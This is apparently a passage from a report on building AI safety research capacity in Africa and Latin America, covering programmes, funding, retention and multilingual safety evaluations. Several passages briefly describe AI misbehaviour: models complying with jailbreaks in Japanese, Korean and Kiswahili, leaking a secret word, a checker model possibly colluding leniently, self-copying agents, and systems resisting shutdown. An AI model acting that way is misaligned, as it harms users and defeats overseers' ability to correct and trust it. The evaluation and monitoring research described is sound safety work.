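One GCRF scheme, Future Leaders – African Independent Research (FLAIR), was an exception to the rule that British institutions held the money. It paid African scientists who had recently finished their doctorates, and the institutions in sub-Saharan Africa that hosted them. It covered many subjects. One project combined climate forecasts with data on more than 30,000 species and found that sudden ecological disruption could begin in tropical Africa before 2030, earlier than previous models had projected. The IPCC's Africa chapter drew on this work, which also informed the African Union's climate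 strategy.

*Accelerating impact* credits FLAIR with better results than GCRF's more scattered grants, but does not give the share of fellows who stayed in research or in Africa. Early- and mid-career awards tended to score poorly in Itad's value-for-money study. That is weak evidence against FLAIR, because those awards also included a scheme for biomedical scientists at British institutions. Paying fellows through an African university gives them a reason to stay while the fellowship lasts. Finding out whether they stay afterwards would require checking where each of them works five years later, which would cost little.

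### Project grants or permanent centres

Many of the problems in both funds came from funding research project by project. A team that spends its first year getting to know its partners and obtaining permits has little time left to reach officials. When the grant ends, the young researchers need new jobs and nobody remains to answer a ministry's questions. The small philanthropic grants to solar geoengineering teams have the same weakness.

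The main alternative is a permanent centre. The best-known model is CGIAR, formerly the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, which has operated for about 50 years and has 15 research centres, mostly in the Global South. *Solar geoengineering research in the global public interest* bases its proposed network of geoengineering centres on lessons from CGIAR's successes and failures. Permanent centres can offer careers, maintain equipment and keep experienced staff who train new researchers. They also suit slow work such as plant breeding, which may take longer than several consecutive grants.

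But CGIAR's age shows only that donors can keep such a network going. Farming is also an easier subject than solar geoengineering, because nearly every government wants better harvests and farmers can judge a new seed for themselves. African governments have rejected solar geoengineering, so a centre for it might struggle to find a host on the continent or to persuade ministers that it was neutral. An international centre also builds capacity mainly where it is located, and if it pays much better than the local universities, it may take their best staff.

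Permanent centres need money every year, and a donor can cut their budgets too. They are also harder to close if the work is poor, whereas a funder can decline to renew a grant. Neither the Newton nor the GCRF evaluation compared projects with centres that had similar budgets, so they cannot show which is the better choice. They do support longer grants and suggest a compromise. A funder could start with small grants to many teams, as GCRF sometimes did, and then pay for permanent posts at the universities where the teams had done well. This would cost less than building a new centre, and the staff would already be working where officials could find them.

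## AI safety programmes in Cape Town and Nairobi

Three organisations in Cape Town and Nairobi are building AI safety research capacity in Africa, with far less money than the Newton Fund had. AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) runs courses, does contract research and hosted an international fellowship in early 2026. The ILINA Program in Nairobi selects promising African graduates and supervises their first research projects. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is a publicly funded centre at the University of Cape Town. All three are young, and most of the evidence about them comes from their own appeals and reports.

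### Courses and contracts at AI Safety South Africa

Most people first encounter AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) through a course. In June 2025 it was recruiting for two twelve-week courses, one on AI governance and one on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Students could join online or in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg or Pretoria. A ten-week course covered the economic impact of AI. Two earlier introductory courses had more than 100 participants each, according to a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The appeal does not include how many participants finished.

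Condor Camp, a separate training camp, brought 24 people together in South Africa in November 2024. According to the organiser's report on Manifund, a third later applied for entry-level positions in the field. All of those applicants passed the first screening, and about two got further. Six participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. These groups may prove the most useful result, because they can recruit new students every year if somebody keeps them going.

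AISSA also does research for the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models. A team of four led by AISSA's founder, Leo Hyams, completed four of the bounties that the institute offers to outsiders. In 2025 the institute awarded AISSA $134,000 for research on the science of evaluations, more than the $117,000 AISSA had received from Open Philanthropy for general support.

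Some of this research aims to make it cheaper to test AI agents on long tasks. Fully testing whether an agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help would be slow and expensive, so researchers look for proxies, which are short tasks whose results predict performance on the long one. Hyams was the lead author of a 2025 workshop paper on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Another member of the group, Jaco Du Toit, spoke about proxies for self-copying at AI Safety South Africa's end-of-year meeting. The meeting's programme, *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025), also lists a talk on whether South Africa should borrow from European AI law.

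The contracts let AISSA offer paid research work to people who have finished their training, which courses do not. They also show that a government wanted the work, though it was Britain's rather than South Africa's.

### Ten fellows in Cape Town

From January to April 2026, AISSA ran the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which covered how AI systems behave towards one another and how they might help people cooperate. More than 1,000 people applied. When the organisers appealed for donations in 2025, they had money for six fellows, at about $20,500 each, and wanted 12 to 15. They argued that six were too few to form a useful network, and they ended up with ten fellows.

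The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helped pay for the programme and oversaw the research. The foundation does not give a number for each country, but since each had at least one fellow, between two and four were from Africa.

The foundation names eight mentors, none of whom worked in Africa. They were at Google DeepMind, the foundation itself, and universities and institutes in North America, Singapore and Germany. The programme's research managers also provided guidance and career coaching. One of these managers was Claude Formanek, a South African doctoral student at the University of Cape Town, who also holds one of the foundation's PhD fellowships, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*.

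One fellow, Akash Kundu, studied whether AI models cooperate more readily with models that seem similar to them. The idea comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This changes if each player can see roughly how similar the other's way of deciding is to its own, and both cooperate only with a similar player. A player that switches to betrayal is then no longer similar, so the other stops cooperating too. Since neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone, cooperation is an equilibrium.

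Kundu presented the research in March at a workshop that AISSA held with the Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University. The research matters for safety because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes unwanted. For example, a company that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work needs to know whether the checker will be lenient.

Two other fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion. Another fellow designed a benchmark that tests whether an agent can tell when sharing private information is appropriate. The fellows produced posters, and some gave talks to more than 80 guests at the University of Cape Town. These are early results, and most of the topics would have suited a fellowship in London equally well, so they do little to test the claim that researchers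 in Africa would find dangers that researchers in the hub cities miss.

Hyams said that the programme had produced "phenomenal outcomes". The foundation's account appeared in June, two months after the fellowship ended, and does not list any fellow's next job. Even a full list of those jobs would have meant little so soon, because a first post or a place on another fellowship may not lead to a career.

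### ILINA's seminar and research projects

ILINA works only with Africans, and it starts earlier in their careers. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law at Strathmore University in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. In its 2024 call for applicants, ILINA offered undergraduates a twelve-week seminar, in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa. Recent graduates could apply for a fellowship, in which they took the seminar and then worked with a mentor on their own research project for at least 20 hours a week over about three months. The projects could also be about animal welfare or pandemics.

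By 2026 the fellowship had a governance track for people with a background in the social sciences or humanities, and a technical track for people with quantitative skills who could program in Python. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing for applicants, describes it as remote, with occasional meetings in person, so someone in Kampala or Accra can take part without giving up a job or moving. But remote fellows miss the everyday contact with colleagues that AISSA paid to create in Cape Town.

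The 2025 seminar assumed no technical knowledge. The first two weeks explained how computers and neural networks work, according to Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*. The next seven covered AI safety governance, including evaluations, limits on computing power and legal liability for accidents. In the last three weeks, students learned how to choose a research question, review evidence and publish. Abungu wrote that the classes would "most frequently refer to the US and the EU". That focus is sensible as the field stands, since most of the rules and nearly all the leading Western companies are there, but students have to work out for themselves what the material means for Kenya or Nigeria.

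ILINA raised its fellows' pay from $3,500 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2026, then requested and received funding through Manifund to pay $12,000, which is closer to what other AI safety fellowships offer. Better pay should help keep fellows through the programme, because good law graduates in Nairobi have other offers. One fellow was researching American tort law and AI while also working as a tax litigation intern at PwC Kenya, according to JEPA Africa's *Amelia Midwa*.

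Abungu's own publications are mostly about how catastrophic AI risk relates to African and other poorer countries. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked whether countries in the Global South could influence how the world governs such risks, even though few of them build advanced systems. A Canadian think tank published *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), which was addressed to those countries' governments. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary working group of experts to advise on advanced AI, which they expect to do disproportionate harm in Africa.

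ILINA has gained a place in international debates through these papers. Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, represented Africa at the Brookings webinar. It is less clear how much of the research has reached African officials.

There is no full record of where ILINA's alumni have gone. By 2024 some had joined GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship or a training programme for animal advocates, and ILINA has since said that others work at leading AI governance organisations. It has not published how many fellows it has had or what share of them stayed in the field. Some left, including a 2023 fellow who used the programme to design a workshop on governing outer space. That fellow has since taught space law at Strathmore in Kenya, according to *The Crew*, the staff page of a space policy organisation.

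### A public hub at the University of Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened on 28 September 2025. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, which produced *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The hub's two leaders are Jonathan Shock, a mathematician who directs the AI Initiative, and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive.

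The money comes from AI for Development (AI4D), a programme of the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre. AI4D has £63.6 million for five years, £53 million of it from Britain, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025). AI4D had set up 12 AI labs at public universities in 11 African countries before the Hub opened. Most of these labs work on using AI for development, in areas such as health or farming. AI4D chose universities because it wanted to train local people over the long term, which is close to the compromise that the Newton and GCRF evaluations suggest.

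The Hub defines safety broadly. In *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025), Shock says that existential risks are important, but that researchers have paid far less attention to election disinformation, surveillance and the effects of AI on jobs in Africa. He also thinks that tools built for Africa's varied languages and data may be more robust elsewhere. The Hub could test this by trying its tools in other regions.

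The Hub's plans include an honours course (a fourth year of university study) on AI safety in Africa, another on technical AI safety, workshops on red-teaming, and a course in AI diplomacy for officials. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. Most of these places are for beginners, and only the doctoral student is on the way to becoming a supervisor. But honours students can go on to higher degrees at the same university, which is harder to arrange after a three-month fellowship.

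The Hub's targets are modest and fairly easy to check. UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* promises at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and "tangible influence" on policy in at least two African countries. Policy influence is the hardest to verify, because a Hub researcher's comments on a draft law could count even if officials changed nothing. It would be better to specify in advance what evidence would count, such as a clause in a law or contract that officials took from the Hub's work.

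The work so far has been mostly preparation. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) covers the Hub's first five months and describes one main line of research under way, on harm to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in what they call learning circles, and use what they hear to classify the harms and keep a register of them, which could help ensure that they are counted. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that in February 2026 Shock also announced an African Compute Initiative to share computing power among universities.

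Working with communities may be slow. The Global Center's national survey of South Africans, which included 3,095 interviews, found that about two-thirds have a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. People can describe being harassed with a faked image without knowing the term, but they may not realise that software made a biased credit decision.

### Who sets the questions and who pays

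The fellowship gave Africans the least control over the choice of subjects. One of its stated aims was to direct talent into areas that the Cooperative AI Foundation had identified, although the UCT AI Initiative's advertisement, *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), invited fellows to propose other subjects.

An African chooses the topics at ILINA, but the choice reflects one side of the dispute over what AI safety covers. In its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program sought research on preventing catastrophic or existential risks, including how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned" about them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found that African strategy documents give little attention to the most advanced systems, so the question is natural for people who believe the danger is real. But it assumes that the governments'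 priorities are wrong, and a fellow who concluded that they were right would not have answered it. Chalmin made a similar complaint about solar geoengineering grants.

The following year's list, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, was better in this respect. Three of its seven subjects are explicitly about Africa or the Global South. These include turning test results and data on AI's effects in African countries into advice for African policymakers, and mapping the harms that advanced AI could do there in particular. Officials are more likely to use that research than an argument that they should worry more.

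The Hub probably has the most local control, because its leaders work in Cape Town and its researchers ask community groups what harms they have seen. But its priorities match those of its funders, whose development programme strongly emphasises gender and inclusion. AISSA would be a more obvious choice for a South African who wanted to study whether models deceive their testers.

Foreign funders pay for nearly all of this work. The fellowship's funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both support work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, recommended $294,000 for Abungu's fellowship, which was originally going to focus on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and the long-term future. It has also funded AISSA, so a change in its strategy could hurt both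 organisations. The Hub is vulnerable because Britain, which supplies most of AI4D's money, is cutting its aid budget, although AI4D is due to run until March 2029.

AI4D, which funds the Hub, measures its effect on policy by counting the countries in Africa and Asia whose scores improve on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center, which co-leads the Hub, produces that index with AI4D money. More than 150 researchers around the world collect and check the data, so the Global Center could not easily tilt the scores. But a country's score can rise for many reasons besides AI4D's grants, and a funder should not rely on a grantee's index to show that its grants have worked.

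### Who stays

None of the three has published a retention rate for either the field or the region. The successes they mention suggest that keeping people in the field may mean losing them from the region. AISSA says in its appeal that Hyams helped at least ten people move into AI safety, including an engineer at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in London, and a MATS fellow. ILINA's examples include GovAI, also in London. These are excellent opportunities for a young researcher in Nairobi, and she may return with contacts and skills she could not have gained at home. But both organisations would count her as a success even if she stayed abroad.

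The Hub has the best chance of keeping people in the region because its students enrol at a South African university, where some could later take academic posts. It still has to find money for those posts after the grant ends. A university place in Cape Town also does not help keep Kenyan researchers in Kenya.

### What an international fellowship builds

The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship gave several reasons for admitting people from around the world. They wanted to help researchers who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere, and to offer a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs. They also hoped to connect Africans with strong researchers from other countries, to meet a growing demand for AI safety researchers at South African universities, and to establish Cape Town as a global hub.

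Visa refusals are a good reason to locate a programme outside Britain and the United States, because an applicant who is refused a visa loses the fellowship however able she is. But Indian and Chinese fellows benefit from this as much as Sudanese fellows do, so it does not show that the programme builds capacity in Africa.

The fellowship had only two to four African fellows, though the same money could have paid for ten. More than 1,000 people applied, including Africans who had published at leading conferences, so the organisers could probably have found ten good African candidates. They would reply that African fellows gain more from a mixed group, whose members will later work at laboratories and universities around the world. That may be true, since much hiring in AI safety depends on personal recommendations. Comparing the African fellows with African applicants who narrowly missed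 a place would help to test this, though the numbers are tiny.

The case is stronger for AISSA as an institution. It now knows how to recruit, house and supervise a research group, and it works with two South African universities. The fellowship also led PIBBSS, a research organisation that had helped run it, to choose Cape Town for its own first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) planned for about 20 researchers, mainly at doctoral level or above, and accepted applications from any country.

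Two international fellowships in a year are good for Cape Town's reputation, but they could turn it into a place where foreign researchers spend a summer and then go home. The city lacks senior researchers who live there. AISSA could reserve some places for Africans and pair each foreign mentor with a local co-supervisor, who would gain experience of supervising and still be there after the fellows leave. Degrees has already turned some of its former grantees into mentors. Formanek, who grew up in the South African system and has managed international fellows while finishing his doctorate, is an obvious candidate to become a mentor in Cape Town, if a university there has a job for him.

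## AI safety programmes in Latin America

Two of the best-known AI safety programmes in Latin America have closed: Condor Camp, which trained students in Brazil, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), run mostly by volunteers, is still growing. All three have had support from the American foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The programmes in Cape Town and Nairobi are all still running, so they offer little evidence about why programmes close.

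### Condor Camp

Condor Camp brought together university students curious about AI safety and people already working in the field. FGV, a Brazilian university whose students attended, describes lectures on alignment and governance, career panels and office hours with visiting specialists. The students also planned projects to finish after the camp. The camp initially focused on existential risks in general, but by 2023 its organisers were concentrating on AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $301,197.

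By 2024, Condor Camp's organisers had run three camps for Brazilian students. They reported that 23% of alumni had done some AI safety research, 25% were organising AI safety groups, and 4% had positions in the field, but they did not say how many alumni there were. If each camp had about 24 students, like the later one in South Africa, 4% would be about three people. One of the two positions they gave as examples is a place on a part-time research programme.

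In the latest Brazilian group, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without the camp. They had enjoyed the camp, and they are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. Only 70% of alumni answered the follow-up survey, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

Some of the camp's results could outlast it. Two students wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on the subject at FGV in Rio de Janeiro. Condor also helped found a student group in Rio in July 2023, but the group remained an unofficial club. Its university, which wanted to become a Latin American centre for AI, later objected to the group's existence and temporarily suspended its support.

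In 2024 Condor turned to other continents. The South African camp in November cost about $61,000, or roughly $2,500 per participant. A team member left before the camp, and the South African partners took on more of the organising. The share of participants who saw funding as an obstacle to a career in AI safety rose from 20% to 40% during the camp, perhaps because they had learned how the field works. The last known event is a camp in Singapore, which Condor Camp advertised in *Condor Global Southeast Asia* for 17 to 19 December 2024.

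By 2026 Condor Camp had wound down. The organisers do not seem to have published an explanation, so the cause is uncertain. Losing a staff member may have contributed, as may moving abroad, which required new partners and a new venue in each country. A camp also has no regular activity to keep people involved between editions.

### The AI Futures Fellowship

The Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM) hosted the fellowship in Mexico City. Aristizábal and Fernandez (2023) wrote in *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* that it would run for eight weeks in January and February 2024 and accept people from any country, including some with no experience of machine learning. Each fellow would agree on a project with a mentor, who would give about an hour a week in return for $1,000 and could work remotely. Open Philanthropy recommended $390,155 for the programme.

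The two main organisers were Colombian. In reply to questions about the project, they said that it was not meant to build an effective altruism community in Mexico, that it was part of a Mexican university, and that most of their close colleagues there were Mexican. But its fellows came from around the world, including some of ILINA's alumni from Africa, and its mentors could be anywhere. When the eight weeks ended, most of the skill the programme had created would have left with the fellows.

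The fellowship had also closed by 2026. The number of people it trained and the reason it ended do not appear to be public. People in Mexico still want to do this work. In *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico*, Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) describe hosting part of an international research competition at two sites, one of them in Mérida. Their group, AI Safety México, wants students, engineers and policy specialists to work on problems relevant to the country.

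### What the collapse of FTX did

A funding crisis hit the region before these closures. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism and AI safety, went bankrupt, and grants that organisers were counting on disappeared. In 2023 a Brazilian who had worked on Condor Camp wrote an account of what followed, based on that work and on conversations with dozens of people running projects in poorer countries.

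Before the collapse, even inexperienced people with an untested idea could get money easily. Afterwards, the remaining funders became slower and more cautious. The organiser thought that experimental projects suffered most, and many projects in poorer countries were experimental.

The people running these programmes were also more likely to be helping to pay their family's bills, and they often felt they had few chances to establish a career. As a result, some had left by the time a grant arrived, months late, and others were unwilling to go back to such unstable work.

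The damage to the field's reputation was also harder to repair where AI safety had no earlier reputation to draw on. Besides the FTX scandal, prominent people in effective altruism faced controversies over racism and sexual harassment. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts reportedly warned newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. The account has no figures showing that projects in rich countries suffered less, but its explanation is plausible, and its writer knew many of the organisers.

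By the time the account appeared, conditions were improving. ChatGPT had made the dangers of AI much easier to discuss, and Open Philanthropy was making grants again, though applicants had to meet a higher standard. The FTX bankruptcy therefore does not directly explain why the two programmes closed. Aristizábal and Fernandez announced their fellowship eight months after it, and Condor was still expanding two years after it.

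The region now has more AI safety organisations. LANAIS, a network for AI safety researchers and policymakers in Latin America, started in June 2025 because its founders found that local efforts were "often isolated, underfunded, or disconnected from the global conversation". In 2026 Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon, the competition that came to Mérida, also had a site in Bogotá. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, Gelves (2026) reports that 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey were trying to move into AI safety, but advises readers to treat the figure with caution. Gelves found that organisers' time was scarcer than money, and hopes to copy what BAISH has built in Buenos Aires.

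### The Buenos Aires hub

BAISH began in 2024. Its monthly events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them new, and more than 80 people have taken its courses, according to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*. Beginners can take a 13-week course with weekly discussions, then join a workshop where participants reproduce recent experiments in their own code. A club meets every two weeks to present papers. Two of the founders, Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo, still take calls from anyone interested in joining.

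Advanced students can then apply for the AI Safety Argentina (AISAR) scholarship. BAISH's *Our Programs* describes six months of in-person research with a mentor, for 20 hours a week, with a stipend of $600 a month and a computing budget. Coefficient Giving funded six scholars in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places. Because the work is part-time and local, students do not have to interrupt their degrees or leave the city, as they would for most fellowships in London or Berkeley.

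BAISH lists seven pieces of research produced by people connected to the hub between June and November 2025: three competition projects, two preprints, a NeurIPS workshop paper and a master's thesis. In one preprint, Sprejer and four co-authors studied whether people can monitor an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes out before an answer. They measured how faithfully this reasoning reflected what had influenced the answer and how completely it covered the relevant factors. One co-author, Iván Arcuschin, has a doctorate from the University of Buenos Aires and took part in the MATS fellowship, which gave him a personal connection to the main technology hubs that many beginners lack.

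The other preprint found that AI systems argue more persuasively for positions they already believe. This matters for supervising AI through debate, because the human judge might respond to a system's confidence as well as its evidence. Joaquín Machulsky's thesis also studied debate, using a standard set of handwritten digit images to test what happens when the debaters have unequal abilities and the judge is weak. This is respectable work for a two-year-old group, but almost none of it required being in Argentina.

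### What the university provides

BAISH has developed around the University of Buenos Aires. One of its advisers, Sergio Abriola, is a professor in the university's computing department and teaches its course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024) sets out a mostly theoretical syllabus. Students learn how a system trained towards one goal can pursue another, and why a capable system might resist being switched off. They also use game theory to study how competition can push developers to take more risks.

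The university therefore gives the hub a supply of students and a teacher whose job does not depend on an AI safety grant. A thesis student like Machulsky can do safety research as part of a degree. The scholarship's organisers can also reach the science faculty directly. *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025), sent to a university mailing list, advertised an online talk in which a specialist from a British government research agency would explain a $70 million programme on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

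The hub lacks money for staff. It has 16 volunteers with limited time, and its grants could not be used for salaries. Its directors donated the money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. In 2026 they appealed for $27,000 to pay for one and a half full-time posts for six months, or $45,000 for two and a half. The larger sum would also pay someone to lead a governance group that would advise Argentine politicians.

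That roughly matches the 2023 account's advice to organisers, which was to start with small courses, then get criticism from experienced people, and approach policymakers only once they had a track record. A bad first impression could lead officials to turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk to them about AI.

BAISH has most likely survived because its members already live in Buenos Aires and can keep meeting cheaply when a grant runs out. Condor had to pay for flights and accommodation before it could teach anyone. The Mexican fellowship shows that a university's name is not enough to sustain a programme, but it helps when the students and teachers belong to the university. Still, BAISH has existed for only about as long as Condor's known run of camps, and volunteers get tired. Its success would be more convincing if it continued under other people after its founders left.

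BAISH also loses some of the people it trains. It has helped at least five members, including directors, get full-time AI safety jobs at organisations such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, and another 20 join outside fellowships and training programmes. Its stated aim is to place Argentines in useful jobs "be it locally or abroad", but each departure abroad makes it harder to find the senior staff it wants.

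### Three strategies and a missing laboratory

A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 describes three strategies. People can join the companies, fellowships and think tanks of the North and influence research from inside. They can build parallel institutions, with their own models and computing power, on the theory that a country cannot shape technology it does not possess. Or they can reshape the agenda by adapting Northern methods to local problems. The researcher prefers the third strategy and compares it to *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, the idea of Brazilian modernists in the 1920s that artists should digest foreign culture and make something of their own rather than copy or refuse it.

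Most of the training programmes follow the first strategy, whatever their organisers' long-term aims. The best example of a parallel institution is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by a Chilean centre and trained on text from across the region. It may give Latin Americans more control over AI, but the researcher found no systematic safety tests of it. Brazilian benchmarks that test models' safeguards in Portuguese are the clearest attempt to reshape the agenda.

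Adapting research to the region is reasonable where local knowledge improves it, such as when safeguards fail in a local language. The case is weaker for a subject such as debate, where a researcher in Argentina may do the same work as one in London. One reader who had studied career choices in Chile replied that people strongly prefer local projects but seldom have a good case for their impact, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union. That is probably right for a student choosing a first job. But if every able student follows this advice, the region will never have the senior people who could make staying worthwhile.

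The map's main finding is that Latin America has talent but no permanent technical safety laboratory. Its universities have strong machine-learning groups, but none has a team with academic posts and computing power for work such as interpretability or testing for dangerous capabilities. Much of the Buenos Aires research therefore comes out of weekend competitions and short projects, and nobody is paid to develop the results further. BAISH lists a sister organisation at the university, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), that works on alignment and evaluations. It could become such a laboratory but would need secure posts and equipment. Governments have not set up such a laboratory either, and a Brazilian safety institute is still a proposal.

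### One foreign funder

The researcher estimates that Open Philanthropy has put roughly $800,000 into building AI safety capacity in Latin America. The grants to Condor Camp and the Mexico City fellowship come to about $691,000, so by this estimate most of the money went to programmes that no longer exist. The estimate is probably low, because those two grants and the $110,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language research group that also works in Europe, already total about $800,000 without the Buenos Aires scholarship.

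According to the map, dependence on one foreign funder weakens the field because universities and other local institutions may keep their distance from a programme that looks like a branch of someone else's movement, and because the programme may close if the funder changes its mind. The professors' warnings after FTX and the trouble in Rio give the first concern some support, though it isn't clear that the university in Rio objected to foreign money. Nobody has tested whether local institutions would be more receptive to the same programme if the money came from Brazil or Argentina.

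The threat to a programme's survival is clearer, although there is no proof that a lost grant closed either programme. When Open Philanthropy's grants to Degrees stopped, the charity had large reserves and years of published research to show other donors. A camp or fellowship that has run only once or twice has neither. Funders can reduce the harm by giving notice, as Open Philanthropy did with an "exit grant" to CAIS, an American AI safety organisation, to cover about a year of its running costs.

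BAISH has several donors, including BlueDot Impact and Kairos, which supports student groups. But both rely on grants themselves, and some of their money is likely to come from Coefficient Giving too. National science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable safety programmes. Until they do, the most secure funding for AI safety in Buenos Aires may be the part of Abriola's university salary that covers his course.

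## Testing AI systems in more languages

Researchers outside the hub cities should have their clearest advantage in testing AI systems in languages other than English. Most of the evidence on whether they find dangers that teams in San Francisco and London miss comes from three projects. These are a joint exercise by government institutes in ten languages, a challenge in Singapore with participants from nine Asian countries, and MiJaBench, a Brazilian benchmark in English and Portuguese. All three found failures that a standard English test would probably have missed. But the gaps between languages were often modest, and no developer is known to have changed a model because of the results.

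### How a safety evaluation works

In an evaluation, testers send a model messages called prompts. Many ask for something harmful, such as help with money laundering, and others are harmless. A grader uses written criteria to decide whether each answer is acceptable. An acceptable answer to a harmful request can be a refusal, or it can steer the user towards something legal. If 15 answers out of 100 are unacceptable, the failure rate is 15%.

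The grader can be a person or another language model, known as an AI judge. An AI judge is cheap enough to mark hundreds of thousands of answers, but testers have to compare its marks with those of human graders in each language before they can trust it.

The easiest way to test a model in a new language is to translate existing prompts, but this can go wrong in several ways. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the report on the joint exercise, describes some examples. One Telugu prompt, which came from a Japanese dataset, asked about the family of a man in Yokohama, and the model replied with nonsense about a film star. Another prompt treated T. S. Eliot's poems as protected by copyright, although they no longer are in Canada. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, quite unlike the way Farsi speakers might chat with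 a model.

A model can also pass a safety test through incompetence. One French answer counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the instruction. A low failure rate in a language may mean that the model is safe, or that it cannot follow a harmful request well enough to help. In the second case, the failure rate could rise as the model gets better at the language.

### Ten languages and two models

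Singapore's AI safety institute led the joint exercise, which ran in the months up to February 2025. Its partners, from the same international network, were in Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain, France and the European Union. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards), but some languages had only part of it. Singapore ran the models, an AI judge marked the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the marks.

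Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. The report does not identify which model received which score. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

Some gaps are larger than the averages suggest. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In the Japanese team's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Overall scores in French and English were only about one point apart, but both models scored 8 to 10 points higher in English on the jailbreaking prompts.

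The local reviewers probably helped most by catching failures that the AI judge missed. Of 400 Japanese answers from one model, they found 81 unacceptable, and the judge had passed 40 of those. For the other model they found 30, of which the judge had passed 19. A laboratory relying on the judge alone would have reported a failure rate of 10% for the first model instead of the 20% the reviewers found. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

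Human reviewers and the judge also disagreed on 15.0% of the Telugu marks and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The Japanese team points out that reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while marking. This probably made them more likely to agree with it, so the true disagreement rates may be higher.

Human marks are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and one sometimes reversed an earlier decision. A single person reviewed all the Farsi answers. Most of the figures come from one run of each test, so small differences between languages mean little.

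### What the Kenyan team found

Kiswahili was the only language in the exercise that originated in Africa. The two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 points within a single category of harm. A Kenyan company choosing between them by their English scores could easily pick the one that performs worse in Kiswahili.

The Kenyan team found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or replied to a different one. Some gave part of a dangerous answer before stating that the activity was illegal. One contained a promise not to reveal a secret word, followed by part of that word. The judge also made simple mistakes, such as missing a refusal that began with "Samahani, siwezi", meaning "Sorry, I can't". The team gives many examples but few counts, so it is hard to tell how common each problem was.

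Local reviewers and the AI judge disagreed on more than 5% of marks in six languages, including Japanese but not Kiswahili. Reviewers therefore changed fewer verdicts in Kiswahili, even though far more Japanese text is available for training models. An AI judge's reliability in a language seems hard to predict from the amount of text available, which is a reason to check each language separately.

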